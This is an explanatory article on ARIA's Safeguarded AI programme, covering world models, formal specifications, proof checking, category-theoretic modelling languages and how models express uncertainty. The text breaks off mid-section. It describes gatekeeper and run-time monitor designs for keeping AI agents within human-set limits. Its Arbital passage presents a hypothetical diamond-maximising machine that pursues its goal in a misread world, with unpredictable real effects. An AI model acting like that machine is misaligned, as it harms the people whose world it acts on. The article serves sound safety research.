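# World Models in ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme: Meaning, Uncertainty and Human Audit

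## What the programme is building, and why its models must match the world

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public agency that funds research and development in the United Kingdom. Its researchers are building a mathematical language, and software to go with it, in which people and AI agents can describe a part of the world precisely enough to prove safety claims about it. For example, a team might describe an electricity grid run by an AI system and prove that the chance of a blackout stays below some figure. The proof is about the description, so it holds for the real grid only so far as the two match. Most of the disagreement about the programme concerns that match.

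The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. It is due to run from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the statement of aims that Nora Ammann wrote as programme director in May 2026. ARIA calls such a document a programme thesis, and the programme has had two.

### A model, a specification and a checker

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general scheme. Its first author, David Dalrymple, better known in the field by his online name, davidad, designed the ARIA programme and was its first director. The scheme has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how a part of the world behaves and responds to actions. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which behaviours of the modelled world are acceptable. A *verifier* provides assurance that an AI system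 meets the specification within the model. At its strongest, this assurance is a *proof certificate*, an argument that a small trusted program can check. Finding a proof may take a powerful AI system that nobody understands, but the checking program can be as short as a few hundred lines of code that people wrote and can read, so nobody has to trust the system that found the proof.

The programme includes a world model because harm happens outside the AI system. Without one, a proof can cover only the relation between the system's inputs and outputs.

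One example Dalrymple and colleagues use is a self-driving car, with models of the car's other components, other road users and the weather. A much simpler version shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the world model contains one car and one pedestrian, each a point on a flat surface. The car travels at 12 metres a second (about 27 miles an hour), and its brakes slow it by 6 metres a second every second. The pedestrian starts a long way off and can move at up to 3 metres a second in any direction, changing course at any time. The specification is that the two never touch while the car is moving. The car's controller has only one rule, to brake to a stop as soon as the pedestrian comes within 18 metres.

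The car, moving at 12 metres a second, takes two seconds to stop and travels 12 metres in that time. The pedestrian covers at most 6 metres in the same two seconds. Together they close at most 18 metres of the gap, so the pedestrian cannot reach the car before it has stopped. This proof does not require predicting where the pedestrian will go, because the model allows every path within the pedestrian's speed limit. The model is a simple example of a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more.

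Now suppose a child rides towards the car on an electric scooter at 6 metres a second. The car brakes at 18 metres, as the rule requires, but they collide about 1.3 seconds later, while the car is still moving at more than 4 metres a second. The proof is still correct, but it covers only pedestrians who move at 3 metres a second or less. It would also not apply on an icy road, because its figure for the brakes would be wrong.

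Dalrymple and colleagues build this condition into their definition. The verifier's guarantee is that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". They separately require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, with conservative over-approximation where feasible. A proof checker can confirm the guarantee but not this requirement, because the requirement is a claim about the real world.

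They also show how doubt about the model can carry through to the conclusion. If a specification covers *n* time steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and there are a thousand steps, that comes to 99.9 per cent. If ε is one in ten thousand and there are ten thousand steps, it comes to about 37 per cent. The formula shows how fast small errors build up over a long deployment, but somebody has to estimate ε from evidence about the world.

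They reply that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that with a world model those beliefs are at least written down. They compare this with road testing. If a car drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while other drivers go on behaving as they did during the test. If those drivers learn to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars, the estimate may no longer hold, and the test record doesn't list the assumption that they won't. This seems a fair comparison of methods, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions in any particular model are true.

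The programme's answer includes a *run-time monitor*, a program that compares incoming observations with the model and signals when the two don't match. In the example, a monitor that tracked speeds could flag the scooter as soon as the sensors measured it at 6 metres a second, and a more cautious backup controller could then take over if enough road remained.

### Two meanings of "semantics"

In the programme's documents, the word "semantics" nearly always has a technical meaning. The *formal semantics* of a language is the rule that assigns a mathematical object to each of its expressions. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first of the two theses, requires every model to have "rigorous formal semantics that define a state space and a dynamics". The state space is the set of all conditions the modelled system can be in, and the dynamics is the rule that links its condition at one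 time to its condition at others. In the car example, a state consists of two positions and two velocities, and the dynamics consists of the braking rule and the speed limits. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the agency has asked its theory teams for a syntax and a formal semantics for the languages in which people, and later AI systems, will write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA expects a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation.

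*Reference* is the relation between a term in a model and the real thing it stands for, and formal semantics does not supply it. The mathematics of the car model contains two points and some limits on their speed, and would describe two robots in a warehouse just as well. The second point stands for a pedestrian because of work done outside the mathematics, where engineers mount a camera, train a program to label what it records, and decide which labels count. Even a complete formal semantics would not settle whether a child on a scooter or a man pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

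The distinction is an old one in arguments about software. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) discussed an American missile-warning system that gave a false alarm in 1960 because of the moon. He asked whether a proof that the system was correct would have prevented the mistake, and whether such proofs should reassure people. He thought not, arguing that designers first form a model of their problem and then write a program in terms of that model. Ladkin calls the conclusion drastic and identifies its premise as the claim that mathematical verification establishes nothing about how the model relates to the real world. Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety, makes the same point in a magazine column quoted by the blogger egdaylight. She writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal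 models", and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

ARIA does not contest any of this. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity, similarly warns that the specification may be incomplete, that the list of threats may omit real routes of attack, and that assumptions about the underlying machinery may fail once the software is in use. ARIA's remedy there is to hire an independent team to attack each verified system. The issue becomes more pressing as proofs become easier to produce, because once AI agents do the proving, people are left to get the model and the specification right. As Ammann puts it, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

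AI safety researchers call a harder form of this difficulty *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of kinds of things, states and relations that a model can describe. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of a model, or of a mind, correspond to the things people care about. The standard illustration is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. It comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Diamond is a deliberately easy target because it has a precise definition (carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms), but two things can still go wrong.

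One problem is *unknown substrate*, where the designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Suppose they know about atoms but not about nuclei, and build a machine that can consider only universes of indivisible atoms. When the machine receives the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation still available to it is a giant computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then pursue diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer, with unpredictable effects on the real one.

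The other is *unknown representation*, where the designers know what diamonds are but cannot find them in the machine's model. Suppose the machine predicts its camera's signal with whatever program does so best. That program may contain a detailed model of the whole room, but nobody has a general rule for reading the number of diamonds off it, because the designers can interpret only the predicted signal. According to Arbital, a working system would meet this problem long before it discovered any new physics, since it would probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds first.

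The car would face the problem of unknown representation if its engineers replaced their hand-written model with a neural network trained on video. The network might predict traffic far better than two points on a plane, but if no part of it corresponded to "pedestrian", the engineers could not apply the specification that the car must not touch one. The scooter, which did not fit the engineers' categories of road user, posed a milder problem similar to unknown substrate. Redrawing the categories can also involve a value judgement. Once the diamond machine learned about neutrons, it would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, which Arbital compares with deciding whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. ARIA plans for people and AI agents to write models together in terms that people understand. This seems to avoid unknown representation, but whether it does remains an open question.

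### From a draft to a second thesis

The plan first appeared in 2022 in davidad's online post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which proposed separating learning a world model from planning with it, and both from acting in real time. The proposal rested on several hypotheses. The most important here, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, was that people could train a world model accurate enough to help end the period of acute danger from AI, and that some group of humans would also fully understand this model, in the sense in which people understand existing science. AI services would do much of the work of writing the model, leaving humans with something like code review.

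He called this hypothesis speculative. He had once held that no formal model can prove anything about real effects, because the map is not the territory, but had come to think it plausible that people could make good enough maps. He also expected that if any of his hypotheses failed, the failure would show before deployment, making the result a flop rather than a catastrophe. That is a strong expectation for the world-model hypothesis, because someone would have to notice before deployment that the model did not match the world.

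Dalrymple carried the idea to ARIA, published the first thesis in February 2024 and revised it later that year. He proposed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would predict the real-world consequences of another AI agent's planned actions and keep the agent within limits that people had set. He intended a demonstration in at least one domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, to persuade governments and companies that they could agree to use powerful AI only within such safeguards. In August 2024 the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio joined as Scientific Director (ARIA, *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*, 2024).

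In the first thesis, Dalrymple wrote that the models would serve as the "root of trust" for certifying a system, so teams of humans must audit them, and the modelling language had to be readable by people as well as suited to formal proof. He also promised a tool with which experts who are not mathematicians could build and refine models of their own fields. However, the target he set for machine-learning researchers allowed less than full human audit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (a specification that must hold in every possible world), and the target was levels 2 to 4. At level 3, human experts in the field have fully audited the model. At level 2, a machine generates the models, and people test them by checking whether they give enough weight to models that scientists have already written.

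ARIA can easily make large changes of plan. Its programme directors typically serve for three years, with a possible extension of two, and they set technical goals and redirect money during the research, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). In 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million grant that would have placed all of the programme's machine-learning work in one new or affiliated non-profit body. Bids were due by 1 October, and on 28 November ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection. In an interview dated the same day, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would arrive without it, and that the selection would more likely than not have ended with no winner.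 ARIA moved the £18 million to a larger and more ambitious toolkit.

ARIA then also cancelled a planned round of grants for cyber-physical applications, in which software interacts with physical or operational processes, in favour of cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, as of June 2026, ARIA explained that the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than open access through a chat interface, but that the speed of progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Dalrymple handed over to Ammann in the spring of 2026, after almost three years as director, and stayed on as Technical Advisor. Ammann had worked on the programme since before its launch.

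Ammann wrote the second thesis, dated May 2026. In it she gives up hope of timely international agreement on gatekeepers and turns to what she calls societal resilience, which includes software and infrastructure that are harder to attack. She promises tools that show people the decisions they need to make, along with edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that "a small human team" can steer and trust the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. People would carefully audit "specifications and assumptions", while the tools would keep the rest of the work legible enough for thorough review.

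In practice, this could be only a small retreat from the 2022 hope that people would understand the whole model, because a world model is itself an assumption of any proof that uses it. Much depends on how large the models become. For scientific models of systems such as climate or epidemics, Ammann accepts that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency.

ARIA divides its programmes into numbered technical areas (TAs). The pivot also changed the numbering, so since May 2026 "TA2" has referred to a different area than before.

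| Area | Work | First thesis | Second thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | The modelling language and its formal semantics | TA1.1 | TA1.1 |
| Infrastructure | Software that stores models and checks proofs | TA1.2 | TA1.2 |
| Interaction | Tools for people to write and audit models and specifications | TA1.3 | TA1.3 |
| Sociotechnical integration | Who decides on acceptable risk, and how | TA1.4 | TA1.4 |
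| Machine learning | AI systems trained to model, prove and act within limits | TA2 | Cancelled |
| Applications | Use in real domains | TA3 | TA2 |

The first four areas were together called "Scaffolding" in 2024 and are now called "Tooling". ARIA has already committed all the funding for them. Some of the theory projects have ended, including Ohad Kammar's at Edinburgh on the core representation and Vanessa Kosoy's on learning theory. ARIA still lists others as active, including David Jaz Myers's at Topos Research UK and Sam Staton's at Oxford.

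ARIA is putting new money into applications, including £20 million through its cybersecurity call of 20 May 2026. It plans to fund three to six teams, at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and another team to try to break it. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for review. Every project must finish by the end of November 2027. The first round closed on 1 July. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, a second ran from 4 September to 31 October, with applicants due to hear by 30 November. As of November, ARIA had not announced which teams it had chosen in the first round.

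## The modelling language and the mathematical meaning of its terms

The rest of the programme depends on the language in which people and AI agents will write world models. ARIA funded work on this language first, with a call for proposals in April 2024, because most of the first thesis depended on the theory teams making progress.

### Why one base for many languages

Scientists and engineers already have many modelling languages, and each suits some systems better than others. An electrical engineer describes a power line with differential equations, which give the rate at which a quantity changes. A planner may describe a cold store with a *Petri net*, a diagram in which events move tokens from one place to another. Questions that involve both systems are harder to answer, such as how much food will spoil if the power fails on a busy day.

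davidad and Lynch (2023), in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, listed what makes such questions hard. (Owen Lynch is a category theorist from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research centre in Berkeley.) A hydraulic machine needs both the mechanics of solid parts and the physics of fluids. A circuit has terminals, and its behaviour depends on whatever somebody connects to them. A digital controller changes in steps while the machine it controls changes continuously. Several sorts of uncertainty, which need a mathematics of their own, come on top of that.

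davidad and Lynch did not expect anyone to solve such models exactly. They wanted a precise definition anyway, as a fixed standard for cheaper approximations. Many of the best current models, they complained, exist only as custom code, and 100,000 lines of loosely specified Python give little reason for confidence on inputs that nobody has run. They describe the full model as a "ground truth" for its approximations. The phrase needs care, because this ground truth is itself a model, and an approximation can match it perfectly while both are wrong about the machine.

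They also rejected a single definition for all systems. A modeller who knows that a system changes smoothly can prove theorems that fail for systems with sudden jumps, and would lose those theorems in a language general enough for both. They planned to keep separate languages, each with a precise meaning, and to define formal translations between them, so that a modeller could move a smooth model into the more general language when it had to be combined with a model that has jumps. They called the common base a *meta-ontology*, able to hold "all necessary ontologies and adapters between them".

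In the second thesis, Ammann argues that hard-coding any one modelling language would limit the programme's applications too early. She wants the base to allow infinitely many states and every type of dynamics, with one mild technical restriction. Roughly, a countable number of bounded pieces must cover the state space, as they do for ordinary three-dimensional space.

ARIA's favourite comparison for its modelling language is with databases. In 1970 Edgar Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed that programmers treat all stored data as relations, in effect tables, and work on them with a few operations. Each operation takes tables and returns a table, so people can chain operations freely without knowing how the machine stores the data. The query language SQL grew out of this. ARIA hopes for something similar for uncertain knowledge, in which joining two models always gives another model.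 Its *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), which summarises a two-day workshop in Birmingham, finds existing languages for "digital twins" (software replicas of real equipment) inadequate. According to the report, people cannot use Modelica or DTDL to write probabilistic models and track their versions, let alone to state proofs about neural controllers.

A language for world models would share a limitation of Codd's model that ARIA does not mention. Codd's model made data easy to combine but left their accuracy to whoever entered them, so a query on a table of customers can be correct even if half the addresses are out of date. The comparison with Codd is too favourable to the programme in one respect, because he needed only one kind of object, the relation, whereas the programme has to accommodate dozens.

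### What ARIA asked for

The 2024 call lists many features for the eventual language. ARIA did not expect any team to address all of them, or even to know all the concepts involved. It thought part of the problem was that mathematical modelling is divided into groups that do not know each other's ideas. The kinds of system on the list fall into five families.

| Family | How the modelled system behaves | A possible use |
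|---|---|---|
| Petri nets | Events move tokens between places | Goods passing through a warehouse |
| Differential equations, with or without randomness | Quantities change continuously, some with sudden jumps | Current in a power line |
| Markov processes, including games with several players | The next state depends only on the present one, through chance and sometimes choice | A machine that may break down on any day |
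| Hybrid systems | Continuous change with switches between modes | A room with a thermostat |
| Probabilistic models | Uncertain quantities depend on one another | The link between a disease and a test result |

The last family includes programs that make random choices, among which ARIA counts large language models. ARIA asked only that "many, if not all" of these kinds of model could be expressed. It was firmer about joining models, saying this *should* be possible in three ways, even for models of different kinds.

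A modeller should be able to combine alternative modes, with rules for moving between them. The car in the earlier example has a cruising mode and a braking mode, and it switches when a pedestrian comes within 18 metres. A modeller should also be able to place models side by side and make them agree at a shared interface. If separate teams model two halves of an electricity grid, the power leaving one half along the connecting line must equal the power entering the other, apart from losses in the line. Finally, the behaviour of one model should be able to set the parameters of another, as when a weather model supplies the temperature that a grid model uses to calculate heating demand.

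ARIA also wanted the language to support statements, and checkable proofs, about how one model relates to another. The strictest relation is *exact simulation*, in which every step of one model has a matching step in the other. For example, a traffic light that counts seconds up to a colour change and one that counts down to the same change are the same for anyone who sees only the lamps.

*Coarse-graining* replaces a detailed model with a simpler one whose states each stand for many detailed states. ARIA pairs it with sound abstraction, in which the simple model over-approximates the detailed one, meaning that it includes every behaviour possible in the detailed model. If nothing bad can happen in the simple model, nothing bad can happen in the detailed one, so a team can prove safety on the simple model, where the proof is easier.

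*Approximation* requires only that the behaviours of two models stay within a stated distance of each other. ARIA suggests a distance based on the Kantorovich distance, which measures how far, on average, probability must be moved to turn one forecast into another. If one forecast gives 20 degrees for certain and another gives 19 or 21 degrees with equal chances, the distance between them is one degree, because all the probability has to move by one degree.

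Each of these relations holds between two models. With coarse-graining, a proof checker could confirm that a pedestrian modelled as a point with a speed limit covers everything that a detailed model of human walking allows. The gap that Smith described in 1985 remains between the detailed model and real pedestrians. Linking models this way is still useful, because people then need to compare only the most detailed model with the world, and they can use measurements of gait and speed that a point model would leave out.

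The demand for version control also matters here, because models have to change when people find errors in them. ARIA wanted a small change in one component to require only a small change in the whole and in its proof. In the car example, engineers who learned about the scooter would raise the pedestrian's top speed from 3 to 6 metres a second. The part of the proof about braking (two seconds and 12 metres) would stay the same, but the last step would change. The pedestrian could now cover 12 metres in those two seconds, so the controller would have to brake at 24 metres instead of 18.

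The list also includes neural networks with a hundred million parameters, which the language must not treat as black boxes, and several kinds of proof certificate. The most ambitious goal is a single composite of models, covering every process that matters to protecting humanity from catastrophe, for a network of safeguarding AI systems to use. ARIA has not repeated this goal in the second thesis.

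### How the theory treats systems

The programme relies on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies things through the arrows between them. An arrow might be a function, a translation or a process. The basic rule is that an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C. Category theorists pay little attention to what A, B and C consist of, which suits a programme that models things as different as a power line and a warehouse.

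For example, a Petri net can model an epidemic in a town of 1,000 people with three places, for susceptible, infected and recovered people, and two events. An infection takes one susceptible person and one infected person and returns two infected people. A recovery takes one infected person and returns one recovered person. Epidemiologists call this the SIR model. *Composition of Epidemiological Models*, a tutorial for the AlgebraicJulia family of open-source modelling libraries, builds it from two smaller diagrams, one for infection and one for recovery, by making them share the place for infected people.

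David Jaz Myers, a mathematician at Topos Research UK, has developed a general account of such constructions. davidad and Lynch summarised an early version in three questions: what a system is, what it means to compare systems, and what it means to compose them. A *systems theory* is a set of answers to these questions. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) expands the questions to six and puts the answers into one mathematical form. Libkind and Myers think people working on different problems need different notions of a system and should not have to agree on one.

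In their scheme, every system has an *interface*, the part that connects it to anything else. The recovery diagram's interface consists of the infected and the recovered. An *interaction* is a pattern for connecting interfaces, and applying it to systems produces a larger system with its own interface. A *map* compares one system with another.

Earlier category theorists had handled interactions and maps separately, or together only with restrictions. Some of their theories had no maps at all. Others had maps only between systems with the same interface, or assumed that every interface divides neatly into inputs and outputs. Libkind and Myers use a *double category*, a structure with two kinds of arrow, so that interactions run in one direction and maps in the other. The structure also has squares, which record when a map and an interaction are compatible. (The full name of their central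 object is a symmetric monoidal loose right module over a symmetric monoidal double category.)

Compatibility lets people replace one part of a model without checking the whole again. Suppose a region's model contains a detailed model of the town, which separates infected children from infected adults. If both groups recover at the same rate, 0.1 a day, adding them together gives a valid map to the simple model, because ten infected people produce one recovery a day whatever the mix. If the simple model also matches the detailed one at the interface with the rest of the region, the theory guarantees a map between the two versions of the regional model.

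The map fails if children recover at 0.2 a day and adults at 0.1. Ten infected adults then produce one recovery a day, while five adults and five children produce 1.5, so the total number infected no longer determines the number of recoveries. The modeller can keep the two groups separate or write a coarser model that allows any recovery rate between 0.1 and 0.2. The coarser model is a sound over-approximation of the detailed one.

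Libkind and Myers also treat the behaviour of a system as a map. For example, a clock that only counts days can be mapped to an epidemic by assigning a state of the epidemic to each day. If the assignment obeys the epidemic's rules, it is a map and describes one possible history. A steady state is a map from a system that never changes. Some proofs can also be treated as maps, including Lyapunov functions, which assign each state a number that always falls and so show that the system settles down.

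Proofs about parts do not automatically give a proof about the whole. For example, suppose that in each of two separate towns early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, an infected person infects 0.08 others a day and recovers at a rate of 0.1 a day. The number of infected people in each town then falls by 2 per cent a day. If a commuter railway joins the towns, so that each infected person also infects 0.05 people a day in the other town, each causes 0.13 infections a day in all, and the total number of infected people grows by 3 per cent a day. The proof that infections fall in each separate town is still correct, but it does not apply to the joined towns.

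One remedy is *assume-guarantee* reasoning, in which the proof for each part includes its assumptions about the neighbours. Here the proofs would assume that cross-infection stays below 0.02 a day, in which case the total falls. Libkind and Myers planned to develop this in later work, and Capucci and Myers did so for Lyapunov functions in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026). Libkind and Myers acknowledge that the behaviour of the parts does not always determine the behaviour of the whole. When it doesn't, they would derive what they can from the parts and study the difference.

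Their 2025 paper covers three families of systems. The first composes by gluing pieces together, as Petri nets do, the second by sharing variables, and the third by feeding outputs into inputs, as systems of differential equations do. The last two match two of the ways of joining models that ARIA asked for. No family is dedicated to switching between alternative modes, although ARIA funded a separate project on Petri nets with several modes, led by Amar Hadzihasanovic at Tallinn University of Technology.

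### One diagram, several readings

The epidemic diagram contains places and events, but it has no formal semantics, numbers or time until somebody chooses a rule for turning it into mathematics. There is more than one reasonable rule.

Suppose that 990 people are susceptible and 10 are infected. An infected person infects 0.3 others a day when everyone else is susceptible, and recovers at a rate of 0.1 a day. One rule turns the diagram into a set of differential equations. Initially, there are 0.3 × 990 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 2.97 new infections and 0.1 × 10 = 1 recovery a day, so the number of infected people rises by 1.97 a day. It peaks at about 304, when about 333 people remain susceptible. Under these equations, the numbers need not be whole, and the same starting point always leads to the same epidemic.

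Another rule turns the diagram into a random process that jumps between whole numbers of people. Infections and recoveries now happen one at a time, at average rates of 2.97 and 1 a day. The next event comes after about six hours on average, and it is an infection with probability 2.97 ÷ 3.97, or about 0.75. After an infection, the town has 989 susceptible and 11 infected people, and the modeller works out new rates.

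With large numbers the two readings nearly agree, and mathematicians can prove how close they stay. They differ a good deal when the epidemic starts with one infected person, because in the equations it always takes off. In the random process, the first event is a recovery with probability ¼, which ends the outbreak. Otherwise there are two infected people, and both of their chains of infection must die out for the outbreak to end. If *q* is the probability that one chain dies out, then *q* = ¼ + ¾*q*², and the solution that applies is *q* = ⅓. So the outbreak dies out early about one time in three.

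A specification might require that no more than 200 people are ever infected at once. The system is certain to violate it under the equations, but satisfies it with a probability of about one third under the random process. The diagram and the rates are the same in both cases, so anyone who audits a proof about the epidemic has to know which rule the modellers used.

A third reading leaves out rates and time and gives only the states the town can reach. It still establishes some facts with certainty. For example, the total population is always 1,000, and the infection cannot end with fewer than ten people recovered, because the ten people infected at the start must all recover.

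The calculation above divides by the population, which assumes that people in a larger town do not meet more people each day. Without that division, doubling both the town's population and the number infected would quadruple the new infections instead of doubling them. Which version is right depends on how people in the town mix.

All these choices concern the mathematics of the model, and a good formal semantics makes them explicit. Neither reading with rates specifies who counts as infected. The ten people might be those with a positive test, those with a fever, or those who can currently pass the disease on. If tests catch only half of infectious people, the true starting point is 980 susceptible and 20 infected. The initial rise is then 3.88 people a day, nearly twice the figure in the proof, but a checker would accept the proof whichever definition of infected was meant.

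Joining models can make the problem worse. If a hospital's model and a survey team's model both have a place labelled "infected", the software can glue them at that place without mathematical error, even if the hospital counted positive tests and the survey team counted fevers. An interface guarantees that two models agree on the value of a shared quantity, but people still have to check that the quantity refers to the same group in both.

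### CatColab

The Topos Institute applies much of this theory in CatColab, a web-based program in which several people can build such models together. The institute's staff showed the other teams how to use it at a programme meeting in Bristol in August 2025, as the mathematician John Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025).

Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) describes four levels in CatColab. The lowest is a *doctrine*, which fixes the general form of the logic and which users never see. The next is a *theory*, which users choose from a menu. One example is the theory of stock-flow diagrams, in which quantities accumulate in stocks and move along flows. Users then draw a *model*, constructing what the institute calls "a specific ontology". For the epidemic, they decide at this step that there are three kinds of people and two kinds of event. The top level is an *instance*,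 in which users fill the model with data.

Users therefore decide what exists in the model, and neither the doctrine nor the theory determines whether three kinds of people are enough. If the disease has a long incubation period, they need a fourth kind, for people who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on. Ideally, an epidemiologist would notice the missing group sooner in the diagram than in a page of code. Some of the funded researchers also see this arrangement as expressing a philosophy of modelling in which models are judged against one another rather than against reality.

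Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), released in January, includes the three readings of the epidemic. A user can simulate one Petri net as differential equations for whole populations or as random events for individuals, and can check whether the net can reach particular states. By June, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), users could compose models in all of CatColab's logics by sharing variables, and could see a diagram of how they had assembled a large model.

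Developers can quickly add new meanings to existing diagrams. *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 2* (2026), on the institute's blog, describes how a developer studying viral infection in spring 2026 went from an idea to a public feature in a matter of weeks, with a net addition of fewer than 150 lines of code. He was studying how target cells and virus particles enter an infection event and infected cells come out. The feature gives existing Petri nets and stock-flow diagrams another possible meaning, and its quick development is good evidence that the common base saves work. Because the same diagram can gain more meanings over time, a saved model needs a record of which one its builders intended.

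The mathematics underlying CatColab is still changing. CatColab had treated every type of object in a model as a category with its own arrows. In February 2026 Evan Patterson, who works on CatColab's design, proposed a revision in *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories* (2026). He argued that many scientific models, including systems of differential equations and stock-flow diagrams, gain nothing from this treatment, and that CatColab needs a way to build them from plain sets. The proposal matters in practice because these are the quantitative models that a safety case would most often use.

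### What the teams have delivered

Baez is a useful source on the state of the work. His methods for composing systems, which his collaborators use in epidemiology, helped inspire Myers's theory, but he chose not to join the programme, partly from unease about AI. His *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), written in February, lists nine ARIA-funded theory projects, on subjects from probability to the philosophy of reasoning. In November he reported a much narrower effort in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on his blog Azimuth. All but a few teams, he wrote, "have been cut off from the main project", although they could go on working on whatever they wanted.

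According to Baez, the three remaining parts were a "categorical core" (software for programming with the concepts of category theory), Myers's double operadic theory, and example applications, including one by Jade Master on coloured Petri nets. Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole arrangement by September 2026.

Baez was not an insider and apologised in advance for errors, so his account may be incomplete. ARIA had also planned part of the change. Its 2024 call set out an exploratory first phase, with 10 to 16 awards and up to £3.5 million, followed by a second phase of about £1.9 million, ending in September 2026, in which one lead author would deliver a single definition. But Baez also says Myers was originally supposed to integrate all the teams' formalisms, and Dalrymple had recently changed this plan. If Baez is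 right, the eventual definition will probably cover less of ARIA's list than the 2024 call suggested.

The 300-page document is hard to find publicly. A draft may exist inside the programme, and a delay of a few months would be normal for a text that long. In May 2026, Ammann still described a reference definition as something "we aim to deliver". Without it, nobody outside the programme can check how much of the list the theory covers or how the theory's parts fit together.

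The theory is coming out in separate papers. Libkind and Myers presented their 2025 paper as the beginning of a series. That August Myers gave a talk, *Composing “flavoured” Petri nets* (2025), on fitting several varieties of Petri net into the same framework. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) addresses systems whose next state is uncertain, a gap in the original theory that matters a great deal for safety. In July 2026 Myers and a co-author returned to the foundations in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which introduces new tools for describing how systems depend on their interfaces. These papers contain substantial mathematics, but engineers could not use them as a reference manual.

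Capucci, who leads one of the funded projects, wrote in a comment under Baez's post on the Bristol meeting that much of the overall effort consists of putting together things that already exist, and that the innovation lies mostly in doing all of it at once. That seems right, and it makes the missing reference definition more important, because that definition would have to combine the pieces.

Hadzihasanovic has built alifib, a working programming language and proof assistant, which he presents in ARIA's programme notebook. Its programs are diagrams, and a run of a program is another diagram, one dimension higher. If a user asks it to evaluate 57 × (12 + 30), the result is a diagram that records every step and has 2,394 at its boundary. People and AI agents can both propose steps, and a small trusted program checks each one.

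The programme has also chosen to invest in a modelling language, the *stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net*, which ARIA introduced in the notebook in a September 2026 post called *SDCPNs*. In these nets each token carries data (its "colour"), the data can change continuously, with or without random noise, and events happen after random delays. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed the nets at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by testing. The nets closely match the programme's needs, since air traffic also combines continuous movement, several decision-makers and rare disasters.

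The post's main example is a supplier that refills a customer's tank of liquid nitrogen. The tank holds up to 54 units, and the supplier sends 12 more whenever the level falls to 15. In the simplest version of the net, without colours or time, a computer can list every state the system can reach, and it proves that the tank never gets so full that it has to vent gas. In a variant, the supplier sends a delivery after the customer has drawn 8 units. Here the computer finds a design error that people could easily miss in a simulation. Some of the nitrogen boils off by itself, so the tank can run dry before the customer has drawn 8 units, and then no order ever goes out.

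That method works only when the computer can list all the states. In the full version of the net, the tank's level and pressure can take any value, so there are infinitely many states and the proofs no longer apply directly. The post describes extending formal guarantees to such models as an open research problem, and other teams in the programme are working on it. For now, users can estimate how often the tank runs dry by running the full model many times, but they cannot get a proof from it in the same way.

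## How a model states what its authors do not know

In the epidemic model, an infected person infects exactly 0.3 others a day. No epidemiologist knows such a rate exactly, and a proof that relies on the figure applies only if the figure is right. ARIA wants modellers to be able to state a range instead, and to prove that a system is safe for every value in the range. A range is a weaker claim about the world than an exact figure, so it is more likely to be true.

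### Probability, nondeterminism and partiality

In the 2024 call, ARIA listed three kinds of uncertainty that world models should be able to combine. davidad and Lynch had given everyday examples of each a year earlier.

*Probability*, which the programme's documents also call stochasticity, is the right tool when a modeller can give each outcome a numerical probability. The weather has regular patterns, but it also depends on countless small movements of air that no forecaster can track, and their combined effect looks like noise. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain is still a precise claim that, over many such days, rain should fall on about 30 in every hundred.

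*Nondeterminism* means that several outcomes are possible and the modeller assigns them no probabilities. davidad and Lynch's example is an opponent at chess. The rules fix which moves are legal, but it makes little sense to write a full probability model of the opponent's brain. The pedestrian in the car example was also nondeterministic, because the model allowed every path within the speed limit. Economists use the term *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, for uncertainty that has not been given a single probability.

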